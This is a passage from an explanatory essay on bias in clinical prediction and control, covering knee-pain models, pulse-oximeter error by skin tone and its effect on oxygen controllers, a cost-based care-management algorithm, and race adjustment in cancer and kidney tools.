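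In 2021, researchers tested the second explanation using knee X-rays from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network on 2,877 of them to predict, from the image alone, how much pain the patient reported in the X-rayed knee. They applied it to the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black.

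Reported pain was on a 100-point scale. The researchers regressed it on group membership and a measure of severity, so that the coefficient on the group gives the difference in pain that severity doesn't explain:

| Group with more pain | No adjustment | Adjusted for X-ray grade | Adjusted for network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
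| No college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounts for 9% of the racial difference in pain and the network's prediction for 43%. How a patient answers questions doesn't show up on an X-ray, so this is evidence that part of Black patients' additional pain came from the knee. The grade had a reporting gap, because Black patients had more pain at the same grade and the images contained signs of it that the grade left out. The patients' own reports allowed the network to find those signs. This is a reason not to assume, as the argument about Hispanic patients in PowerED does, that the self-report is the distorted variable.

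The network's predictions still tracked pain after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, which suggests that it was not just recognising a patient's race from the image and predicting the average pain for that race. The researchers also trained a version without any Black patients, so it could not learn how much pain Black patients report. This version still explained about a fifth of the racial difference in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Versions trained on the same number of people, but with Black patients included, explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average.

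Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) warn that neural networks are good at finding such shortcuts. According to Dartmouth Health, models trained on X-rays from the same initiative could "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and outcomes differed between clinical centres, so a model could predict outcomes partly by recognising the centre. In the 2021 study, the researchers checked for this by training the network on four of the five centres and testing it on the fifth. It explained an average of 31% of the racial difference, compared with 7% for the grade.

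The predictions are poor for individual patients. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain, and the grade explained 10%. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, reached 14% with a similar network, but they used data from the same initiative, so their result does not test the approach on a new population. Their model identified 56% of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. But with a similar cut-off for pain, it also wrongly flagged 39% of all knees below the cut-off.

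The grade affects treatment because surgeons are more likely to replace a knee that looks bad on an X-ray. In the 2021 study, researchers simulated a rule that offers surgery to patients with severe pain and a grade of at least 3. This made 11% of Black patients' knees eligible. When they ranked knees by the network's prediction instead of the grade, and counted the same number as severe, the share rose to 22%. They couldn't observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit.

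Records from another population suggest that actual decisions follow the grade. In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) studied 33,553 patients from the Emory health system. Among those with pain records, a one-standard-deviation increase in the grade doubled the rate of knee replacement, while the same increase in reported pain raised it by only 5%, which could be due to chance. This may understate the role of pain, because the model also adjusted for patient clusters that the researchers had formed partly from pain scores. Black patients made up 54% of the cluster with severe pain but only moderate grades, compared with 29% of the cluster with the worst grades.

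White patients had replacements at 1.5 times the rate of Black patients after adjustment for grade, pain, cluster, age and sex. The records don't include insurance, income or patients' wishes, any of which could contribute to this difference. Surgeons and patients made the decisions, not a learned policy.

Greater pain also doesn't prove greater need, if need means how much a patient would benefit from surgery. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues cite a review that found worse outcomes after knee replacement for Black patients than for white patients. However, patients who start in more pain can gain more from an operation than others and still end up worse off.

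## Pulse oximeters: a sensor that reads differently by skin tone

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates *oxygen saturation*, the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. At the same true saturation, it tends to read higher in people with darker skin. This reporting gap comes from the sensor, not from how patients answer questions. A blood sample shows what the oximeter should have read, whereas it is hard to know which is closer to the truth when an X-ray grade and a pain score disagree. Hospitals start oxygen and some drugs when the reading falls below a cut-off, and some machines automatically adjust a patient's oxygen to keep the reading on target.

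### How the device turns light into a percentage

The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger. As *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, explains, haemoglobin with oxygen and haemoglobin without it absorb the two colours differently. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, so the pulsing part of the signal comes from the arteries, while the steady part comes from everything else, including skin. The device divides the pulsing part by the steady part for each colour and compares the results:

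$$R=\frac{\text{pulsing}_{\text{red}}/\text{steady}_{\text{red}}}{\text{pulsing}_{\text{infrared}}/\text{steady}_{\text{infrared}}},\qquad \text{reading}\approx 110-25R.$$

The second formula is a textbook approximation. Manufacturers fit their own version by lowering the blood oxygen of healthy volunteers while sampling their arterial blood.

The division doesn't completely cancel out skin pigment, even though pigment absorbs about the same amount of light throughout a heartbeat and so should drop out. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found in live pigs that pigment makes red-light absorption change less as saturation changes. One possible reason is that the device's lamps emit a range of wavelengths, and pigment absorbs some of them more than others. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* describes a simulation in which the width of that range affected the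 size of the error.

Suppose, for illustration, that pigment removes a quarter of the response. At full saturation R is 0.4, and at a true saturation of 92% it should rise by 0.32, to 0.72. With pigment it rises by only 0.24, to 0.64, and the device shows 94%. At a true saturation of 84%, the device shows 88%. The error grows from two points to four as saturation falls, so it is largest for the patients who most need oxygen. Clinical studies also find larger errors at lower saturations.

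### Comparing the reading with arterial blood

In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of each reading. Among readings between 92% and 96%, which look safe, they counted how often the true saturation was below 88%. Doctors call these cases *occult hypoxaemia*, or hidden low oxygen. Most physicians start to intervene at 88%, according to the University of Michigan's *Racially biased oxygen readings could be putting patients at risk*.

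Among patients receiving oxygen at the Michigan hospital in 2020, the researchers found hidden low oxygen in 88 of 749 measurements from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from White patients (3.6%). Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation barely changed these figures. In older records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the rates were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for White patients.

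These percentages don't measure the reporting gap directly, because they compare patients with similar readings rather than equal need. If more of the Black patients had low oxygen, even a device that was equally accurate for everyone would have missed more cases among them. Laboratory studies avoid this problem by bringing volunteers to the same saturation. According to *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), these studies suggest that some oximeters differ in accuracy between light and dark skin, especially at low saturations.

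Clinical studies can also compare the average error, which is the reading minus the arterial value. Fawzy, Wu and colleagues did this for adults with COVID-19 in two studies. *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment* (2022) had paired measurements for 1,216 patients at five hospitals, and *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (2023) had them for 24,504 patients from a network of 186 hospitals.

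Both studies used patients' recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin tone. Starnes, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *Pulse Oximetry and Skin Tone in Children (POSTer-Child)*, measured skin tone directly with a spectrophotometer. They enrolled 320 patients under 21 who were having a heart catheter procedure, and recorded readings from two brands of oximeter at the same time as the blood measurement. *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation* pooled earlier studies by skin tone. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes figures from a study of 151,070 people, many of them surgical patients.

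The table shows how much more the device overestimated saturation in the darker-skinned or Black group than in the lighter-skinned or White group.

| Source | Groups compared | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation* | Dark and light skin | 0.6 |
| Large study in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* | Black and White patients | 0.8 |
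| Fawzy and colleagues, 2023 | Black and White patients | 0.9 |
| Fawzy and colleagues, 2022 | Black and White patients | 1.2 |
| Starnes and colleagues, Nellcor device | Darkest and lightest skin | 1.6 |
| Starnes and colleagues, Masimo device | Darkest and lightest skin | 2.3 |

All six gaps are in the same direction. The largest come from the study that measured skin tone at the bedside, which makes sense because each racial group includes a range of skin tones. However, that study had only about 70 patients in the group with the darkest skin, and they were young people with heart conditions.

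The readings are also noisier in darker skin. In the children, the standard deviation of the Nellcor error was 2.4 points for the lightest skin and 3.5 for the darkest. In the large study, it was 6.3 for White patients and 9.1 for Black patients. As in the college-admission model of Garg and colleagues, subtracting a group's average error does not reduce this extra noise. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) adds that the racial difference in average error grows as the reading falls, so a correction that is right at 96% would be too small at 88%.

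### Delays in treating COVID-19

During the pandemic, hospitals used saturation cut-offs to decide who should get certain drugs. In a 2022 study, Fawzy and colleagues looked for patients whose true saturation had probably fallen to 94% or below before staff noticed. Of 1,903 such patients, staff never recognised 451 as eligible, and 55% of those 451 were Black. At any given time, a Black patient still waiting was 29% less likely than a White one to be recognised as eligible. Among patients who were eventually recognised, Black patients waited a median of one hour longer.

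Most of these patients had no arterial sample at the crucial time, so the researchers predicted their true saturation with a statistical model that included race. For the same reading, the model assigned Black patients a lower true saturation. The model therefore produces some delay in recognition regardless of what the staff did, so the result is better evidence of the gap's likely size than of actual delays in treatment.

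The 2023 study instead used measured saturations from 8,635 patients whose readings on admission were at least 94% without extra oxygen. Fawzy and colleagues counted a need for treatment as unrecognised if a patient's first arterial value was below 94% while the oximeter showed 94% or more. The odds of this were 1.46 times as high for Black patients and 1.18 times as high for Hispanic patients as for White patients. Patients with an unrecognised need got remdesivir or dexamethasone after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours when the oximeter agreed with the blood sample.

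This study comes closest to showing the whole path from skin tone to a delayed treatment, but the average effect is small. If 20% of White patients had an unrecognised need, an odds ratio of 1.46 would imply that 27% of Black patients did too. For every 100 patients in each group, seven more Black patients than White patients would then face a typical delay of about 50 minutes. The delay appeared longer for Black patients than for White patients, but the difference could be due to chance.

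The true effect may be larger, because the analysis includes only patients who had an arterial blood test, which revealed what the oximeter had missed. As the researchers point out, this leaves out patients with falsely high readings who never had the test. Those patients are the most likely to receive no treatment.

Patients with an unrecognised need also had 2.4 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days. A delay of 50 minutes is unlikely to explain this by itself. Staff may have sent some patients home too early because their readings looked good. The estimate is also based on only about 75 readmissions. Deaths were not more common among these patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found the evidence too limited for firm conclusions about whether the clinical effects of hidden low oxygen differ by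 race.

Sleep clinics have a related problem when they use drops in the oximeter reading to count how often a patient's breathing is blocked. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that, of the breathing events found from airflow, oxygen-based scoring picked up about 20% fewer in Black participants than in white participants. An oximeter that always read two points too high would still show every drop in full. One that responded too weakly to changes, as in the pig experiment, would show smaller drops, which could explain the missing events. But the same blockage may also lower oxygen by different amounts in different people, for instance because of their age or weight.

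### A controller that steers by the reading

An automatic oxygen controller repeatedly compares the oximeter reading with a target and adjusts how much oxygen the patient breathes. *Closed–loop oxygen usage during invasive mechanical ventilation of pediatric patients (CLOUDIMPP)* was a randomised trial in which ventilated children had two hours each of automatic and manual control. The controller used oximeter zones like those nurses often use. The trial excluded children with skin darker than type 4 on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, so it can't show how the controller behaves for the patients most at risk from the error.

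Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to choose ventilator settings. *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) builds on earlier attempts to optimise ventilation and to wean patients off it. No known published study tests an oxygen controller or a learned ventilation policy by skin tone, but the effect of a fixed target is simple to work out.

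Two hypothetical patients each have a true saturation of 94%, which is also the controller's target. The oximeter is accurate for the patient with lighter skin, but for the patient with darker skin it registers only three-quarters of any fall below 100%, as in the earlier calculation.

1. The patient with lighter skin reads 94%, and the controller changes nothing. The other patient reads 95.5%, so the controller reduces the oxygen.
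2. It stops when the reading reaches 94%. The true saturation of the patient with darker skin is now 92%.
3. Both patients get worse, and their true saturations fall by eight points, to 86% and 84%. The readings are now 86% and 88%.
4. If the controller adds two percentage points of oxygen for every point below target, it adds 16 for the patient with lighter skin and 12 for the other, whose true saturation is lower.
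5. An alarm set to sound when the reading drops below 88% has gone off for the first patient but not for the second.

In the phone service, a patient whose need kept rising eventually reached the cut-off and got a call. Here, the shortfall lasts as long as the controller runs. Even if the second patient recovers, the controller reduces the oxygen again until the reading is back at 94% and the true saturation is back at 92%.

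The two-point error is at the upper end of the measured gaps. If the error were 0.9 points, as in the larger COVID-19 study, the controller would hold the second patient at about 93%. Whether a steady difference of one or two points harms a patient is much less certain than the difference itself.

### Which conditions for withheld treatment hold

Of the conditions from the worked example, the reporting gap has by far the best evidence here, because an arterial blood test measures need without depending on the oximeter. The test measures blood oxygen rather than how much a patient would benefit from more, but the two are closely related when saturation is very low.

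A controller is designed to act on the oximeter reading. Doctors also see the patient and may order blood tests, so their decisions may depend on the reading less. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, used a causal model to separate the effect of race through oximeter error from its other effects. They found that the error had little effect on how often patients went on a ventilator and a larger effect on how long they stayed on one, though the size of the latter effect varied between datasets. A controller that acts only on the reading lacks the other information that may have limited the error's effects in this study.

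Patients in a well-supplied hospital usually don't compete for oxygen, but one can still get too little because the saturation target limits how much each receives. The target exists because too much oxygen can also do harm. Outside hospital, cost matters more. The University of Michigan article quotes the physician Michael Sjoding's concern about patients with diseases such as emphysema, who can qualify for oxygen at home if their saturation is below 88%. In the example above, a patient's true saturation would have to fall below 84% to qualify.

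In a one-off decision, a small sensor error can harm only patients near the cut-off. The COVID-19 studies show that many patients were that close. A controller puts every patient in this position by moving them to the target and keeping them there, so even a small error affects everyone in the group.

The last condition is that the policy can't correct the error. A simple controller can't because it doesn't learn. If its designers judge it by how long patients stay at the target reading, the patient held at 92% counts as a complete success.

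### Would a reward based on survival correct the error?

A learned policy could use survival as its reward, and oximeter errors don't affect the record of who survived. In principle, as in the worked example, a policy given each patient's skin tone could then learn that, at a reading of 94%, a patient with darker skin needs more oxygen than one with lighter skin. A blind policy, which lacks that input, would learn a single rule that mostly suits the skin tones most common in its data.

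In practice, an error of one or two points is very hard to detect from survival. Suppose a slightly lower saturation raised the risk of death from 10% to 11%. A randomised trial would need nearly 15,000 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To learn a separate rule for darker skin, the policy would need about that many patients with darker skin under each setting. The 2023 study, with data from 186 hospitals, had paired measurements for 3,922 Black patients.

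Hospital records also come from staff who were following the same oximeter, so few patients with a normal reading got extra oxygen. Those who did may have looked unwell in ways the record doesn't capture, and more of them may have died for that reason. A policy trained on these records could learn that extra oxygen is harmful. Outcomes were similarly misleading in the 2023 study, where patients whose need the oximeter missed had odds of dying 0.84 times those of patients whose need it detected, a difference that could be chance. The patients with low readings were probably sicker, since falsely high readings can hardly have protected the others. Hospitals also tend to record race rather than skin tone, so even a policy that used the recorded attribute would be correcting for the wrong variable.

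Arterial samples are a more promising source of correction. If a patient's oximeter reads 94% and the blood sample shows 92%, a policy with memory could subtract two points from that patient's later readings without knowing their skin tone. This would work well if each patient's error stayed the same, but *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans' hospitals, suggests that it often doesn't. Even when a recent reading had agreed closely with a blood sample, a later normal reading was less reliable at ruling out a saturation below 88% in Black patients than in White patients, for whom it was fairly reliable. The policy would therefore need repeated samples, each of which requires drawing blood from an artery.

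### Fixing the sensor

A more accurate oximeter would correct the state before any policy uses it. The FDA's current guidance dates from 2013 and only recommends that manufacturers test their devices on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review describes an analysis of the summaries the agency publishes when it clears a device for sale. Only 25% of those published since 2016 contain any of 17 search terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour.

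In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA proposed much stricter criteria. Manufacturers would test each new device on at least 150 healthy adults, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The largest difference in average error between groups would have to be below 1.5 points at true saturations above 85%, and below 3.5 points from 70% to 85%. The FDA expects that some oximeters already on the market could meet these criteria without major changes.

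A separate limit for the difference between groups is important because a measure of overall accuracy can hide that difference. Regulators measure overall accuracy by the root mean square error, which combines average error and noise, and the usual limit is 3. In the study by Starnes and colleagues, the Nellcor device scored 3.04 across all patients, just above the limit, but 4.21 for those with the darkest skin. In July 2026 the FDA cleared a Philips sensor that scored 1.6 across diverse skin tones, as Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*. That is a good overall score, but it doesn't show how much accuracy differs between groups.

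The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made finishing it a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The proposed limit would also permit the Black–White gaps of 0.9 and 1.2 points from the COVID-19 studies, although those gaps were measured in sick patients and between groups that each include many skin tones. If a device was accurate in lighter skin but read 1.4 points too high in darker skin, a controller with a target of 94% would hold patients with darker skin at a true oxygen saturation of 92.6%.

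## Health costs and family history: two tests from clinical prediction

An oximeter's error distorts the inputs to a decision. An algorithm can also go wrong because of the quantity it learns to predict, and two American studies let us examine these problems separately. Both concern prediction algorithms rather than reinforcement learning. The algorithms estimate a patient's future costs or cancer risk, and people decide how to act on the estimate. The study of health costs isolates the objective, which corresponds to the reward in reinforcement learning, while the study of family history isolates the inputs, which correspond to the state.

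### A score that predicted spending

Many health systems in the United States run care-management programmes that give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. By industry estimates, such algorithms cover about 200 million people a year.

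The algorithm was attribute-blind. Its inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The health system automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients who were above the 55th percentile.

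Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared each score with the patient's actual costs and health in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The comparison of severity matters because illnesses are counted only if they are diagnosed, and people who see doctors less often may get fewer diagnoses.

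However, the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit that compared predicted costs with actual ones would have found little wrong.

The two results fit together because Black patients' care cost less than that of equally ill White patients. For patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the difference was $1,801 a year, even though all of them had insurance. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more of their costs came from emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest many possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes, but they can't separate them with their data. Whatever the cause, costs have a reporting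 gap because they understate how ill Black patients are.

Comparing enrolment rates would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 19.2% of those in the programme, so they enrolled at about 1.8 times the rate of White patients. The programme therefore favoured them by the standard of demographic parity. But Black patients also averaged 1.9 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for White patients, and their higher enrolment rate did not fully reflect this difference.

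### Why more data would not have helped

The algorithm was designed to predict costs, and it predicted them well. Even with unlimited data and a perfect learning method, it would rank a patient below an equally ill patient whose care costs more.

Giving the algorithm each patient's race would probably have changed little. Black patients cost only 3% to 4% more than White patients with the same score, so a cost model that used race would have raised their scores by roughly that much. Yet at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The racial gaps in the inputs and in the predicted costs nearly cancel because both come from the same history of visits and bills.

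A reinforcement learning policy that used savings as its reward could do worse. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that care-management programmes try to prevent medical crises but increase spending on other things, such as primary care and help at home. If a patient who has gone without care joins a programme and starts seeing a doctor, their costs rise and the policy receives a negative reward. The policy could then learn to avoid enrolling such patients.

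### Predicting illness instead

To test whether the objective was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three left out race and used the same training method, but each predicted a different outcome. For each model, they then looked at the 3% of held-out patients with the highest scores. The table shows how many of these patients were Black, and what share of all patients' costs and active chronic illnesses they accounted for.

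| Model predicts | Black patients in top 3% | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, although the model still did not use race. The patients selected by the new model accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, so a health system that mainly wants to save money might still prefer to predict costs.

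Obermeyer and colleagues also give a larger figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients selected automatically. This rise comes from a simulation, not from changing the predicted quantity. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm would have to predict.

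The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the predicted quantity to a combination of health and costs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

In 2019 the improved version was still planned for a future release. In a 2023 interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer said that many of the algorithms used for this purpose had the same bias. In June 2026, in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode from the health policy research organisation KFF, he discussed how far the industry had come since his study.

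Doctors had the final say on many patients and had more information about them than the algorithm used, but they corrected the scores very little. Of the people enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the health system had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level.

This is strong evidence that a blind algorithm passed over sicker Black patients when it allocated a scarce treatment. It is weaker evidence that those patients lost benefit as a result, because the study measured need by illness and did not test the programme designers' assumption that the sickest patients would gain the most.

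### Family history of cancer

People whose relatives have had colorectal cancer have a higher risk of it, so doctors may screen them earlier or more often. But a record of no family history can mean that the patient has no affected relatives, that the patient doesn't know, or that nobody asked. If the last two are more common for Black patients, the same entry is weaker evidence of low risk for them.

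In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested this on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 who had never had colorectal cancer. Of these, 69% were Black and 31% White. They came from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited them between 2002 and 2009, mostly at community health centres in twelve southeastern states.

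Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% vs. 4.4%). But a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the disease over the next ten years (1.5% vs. 1.3%), even though they were younger on average.

A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for White participants after adjustment for age, but made no visible difference for Black participants. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and theirs was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.29).

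Zink and colleagues then built two models of ten-year cancer risk. Both used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking and drinking. Only one used race, and it could give family history a different weight for Black and White participants.

The blind model had to give family history the same weight for everyone, and it raised the odds of cancer by 26% for anyone who reported one. The model that used race raised the odds by 80% for White participants and 2% for Black participants, so the blind model's increase was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, the model that used race also put the odds 38% higher for Black participants than for otherwise similar White participants.

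The blind model underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk, while the model with race was closer for both. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half of the test group that the blind model ranked as higher risk, and 74.4% when the model used race. If the test group had the same racial mix as the whole cohort, the blind model put about 48% of Black participants and 55% of White participants in the higher-risk half, and the model with race put about 54% and 41% there.

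Using race only slightly improved how well the model ranked people by risk. A common measure of ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen person who develops cancer had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. This probability rose from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 among White participants. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, so neither model predicts cancer well. Using race mainly corrected the general level of predicted risk for Black participants and did little to show which of them would get cancer.

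### How much missing family histories explain

Zink and colleagues conclude that under-reported family history is an important reason for their results, but a rough calculation suggests that it explains only a small part of the underestimated risk. Suppose that 8.4% of Black participants really had a family history, the same share that White participants reported, and that it raised their odds of cancer by the same 74%. Since 5.9% reported one, another 2.5% would have an unrecorded family history.

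These people would make up 2.7% of the Black participants without a recorded family history, and they would raise the average risk in that group by about 2%, whereas the measured difference was 38%. Missing histories would lower the odds ratio between reported history and cancer only slightly, from 1.74 to about 1.71. Even if Black participants had reported only one in four of their true family histories, the average risk would rise by 14% and the odds ratio would still be about 1.5, well above the measured 0.98.

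Other errors must therefore contribute, or family history must matter less for Black participants. Some of them may have reported colorectal cancer in a relative who had a different cancer. Such false reports weaken the association much more than missing reports do. A known family history may also lead to screening that prevents cancer, although both models accounted for past screening. Zink and colleagues point to unequal screening, access to care and environmental causes to explain the higher risk among Black participants without a recorded family history.

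Together, the blind model's inputs understate Black participants' risk, and family history explains only some of this. Using race helps no matter which input causes the error, provided the record of who developed cancer is accurate. The researchers took that record from follow-up surveys, cancer registries and death records. It could still miss undiagnosed cancers, but it depends much less on spending than the health-cost algorithm's objective did. The findings on family history also held when the researchers defined the outcome in other ways.

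The study did not track whether people were screened, so it doesn't show that a blind model caused anyone to miss screening. Since 2021, US guidelines have recommended screening for everyone from the age of 45, so a risk model would mostly affect people whom a doctor might screen earlier or more often than the guidelines recommend.

### The case for removing race

These results conflict with a movement to remove race from clinical tools. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) warned that tools that "correct" for race may direct more attention or resources to white patients than to minority patients. Opponents also object to the category itself. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* says that race is a social and political classification that matches genetic ancestry poorly, and that its use in medicine may reinforce disproven ideas about biological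 differences. The NYC Health Department, which set up a coalition against race-based tools, says that "inaccurate, unscientific notions of race as biology" have for generations served to justify harmful treatment.

The best-known example is the formula doctors use to estimate kidney function from a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Older versions also included race, which raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16% to 18%, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*. This made their kidneys look healthier. Suppose patients can join the transplant waiting list once their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate is 17.5 without the race term gets about 20.5 with it, and can't join until their kidneys get worse.

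Using race made Black patients more likely to be treated under the cancer model, but less likely under the kidney formula. Whether the kidney term was a mistake depends partly on whether Black patients' kidneys worked better, on average, than those of other patients with the same creatinine. If they did, the term made the average estimate more accurate. If they didn't, it only delayed treatment. But even an adjustment that is right on average can be badly wrong for an individual, and a racial category covers people with very different ancestry and lives.

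The two sides partly agree. Zink and colleagues accept that some race adjustments rest on dubious data or racist beliefs, and want researchers to study the consequences before removing the others. DiMe, a digital medicine society that advises on removing racial bias, also opposes removing every adjustment and recommends replacing race with more relevant social and clinical information. This would be better where such information exists. If a questionnaire could reliably establish each patient's family history, there would be less reason to include race in a model to make up for missing answers.

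### What has happened since the removals

The strongest evidence on patients comes from kidney transplants. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for the US waiting list, banned race-based formulas for kidney function on 27 July 2022 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). In January 2023 it told hospitals to find Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and restore their lost waiting time. Over the following year, 32% of Black candidates' listings had waiting time restored, according to a study described by CU Anschutz.

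A later study covered more than 181,000 adults on the waiting list. Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) reports that by June 2025, over 21,000 candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, typically 1.7 years. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients* reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The epocrates summary describes the increase as short-term.

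This effect comes from giving back waiting time rather than from removing race from the formula. Hospitals had to know which candidates were Black to correct their waiting times, so the remedy used race. The remedy also goes further than counterfactual fairness requires.

Removing race has made little difference to accuracy in at least one other tool. A calculator from 2007 estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean, and included correction factors for African American and Hispanic women. AAFP's *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools* reports that a new version without race has excellent calibration and ranks women about as well as the old one. Similar overall accuracy doesn't guarantee similar accuracy in each group, as the cancer study shows.

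The consequences are harder to judge for tests of lung function, which compare a patient's breathing with the normal range for similar people. Specialists have moved from separate reference values for each race to values averaged across races. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, note that these reference values affect medical care, insurance and employment for hundreds of millions of people. If the change makes a patient's lungs appear weaker, it may help them get treatment or compensation, but it may also rule out an operation or a job. Zink and colleagues call for caution and cite, among other studies, one on lung tests before cancer surgery.

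Removal is also far from complete. A study described by For The Record in 2025 identified 48 race-based calculators, only seven of which had versions without race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more specialties and institutions are abandoning race-based tools. But McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that health systems have adopted even the new kidney formula unevenly. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (2026) gives hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry in a model.

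### When it helps to use the attribute

The health-cost and cancer studies fit a single rule, which a little algebra makes exact. Let Z be 1 for members of a group whose need the inputs understate by *a* points, and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the outcome in the training data understates the same group's need by *b* points. With true need N, the input S and the recorded outcome R are

$$S=N-aZ,\qquad R=N-bZ.$$

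A regression that uses both S and Z then learns

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid S,Z]=S+(a-b)Z.$$

The group needs a correction of *a* points but gets only *a* − *b*, so the estimate of its need is still too low by *b*. A blind regression adds the same amount to everybody's estimate. If a share *p* of the people with a given score belong to the group, that amount is *p*(*a* − *b*), and the group's need comes out too low by

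$$a-p(a-b)=(1-p)\,a+p\,b.$$

This is a weighted average of the two gaps, so it is larger than *b* whenever *a* is. Using the attribute therefore helps the group if the outcome understates its need by less than the inputs do, makes no difference if the two gaps are equal, and harms the group if the outcome has the larger gap. All the variants of the phone service with a fixed reporting gap follow this rule.

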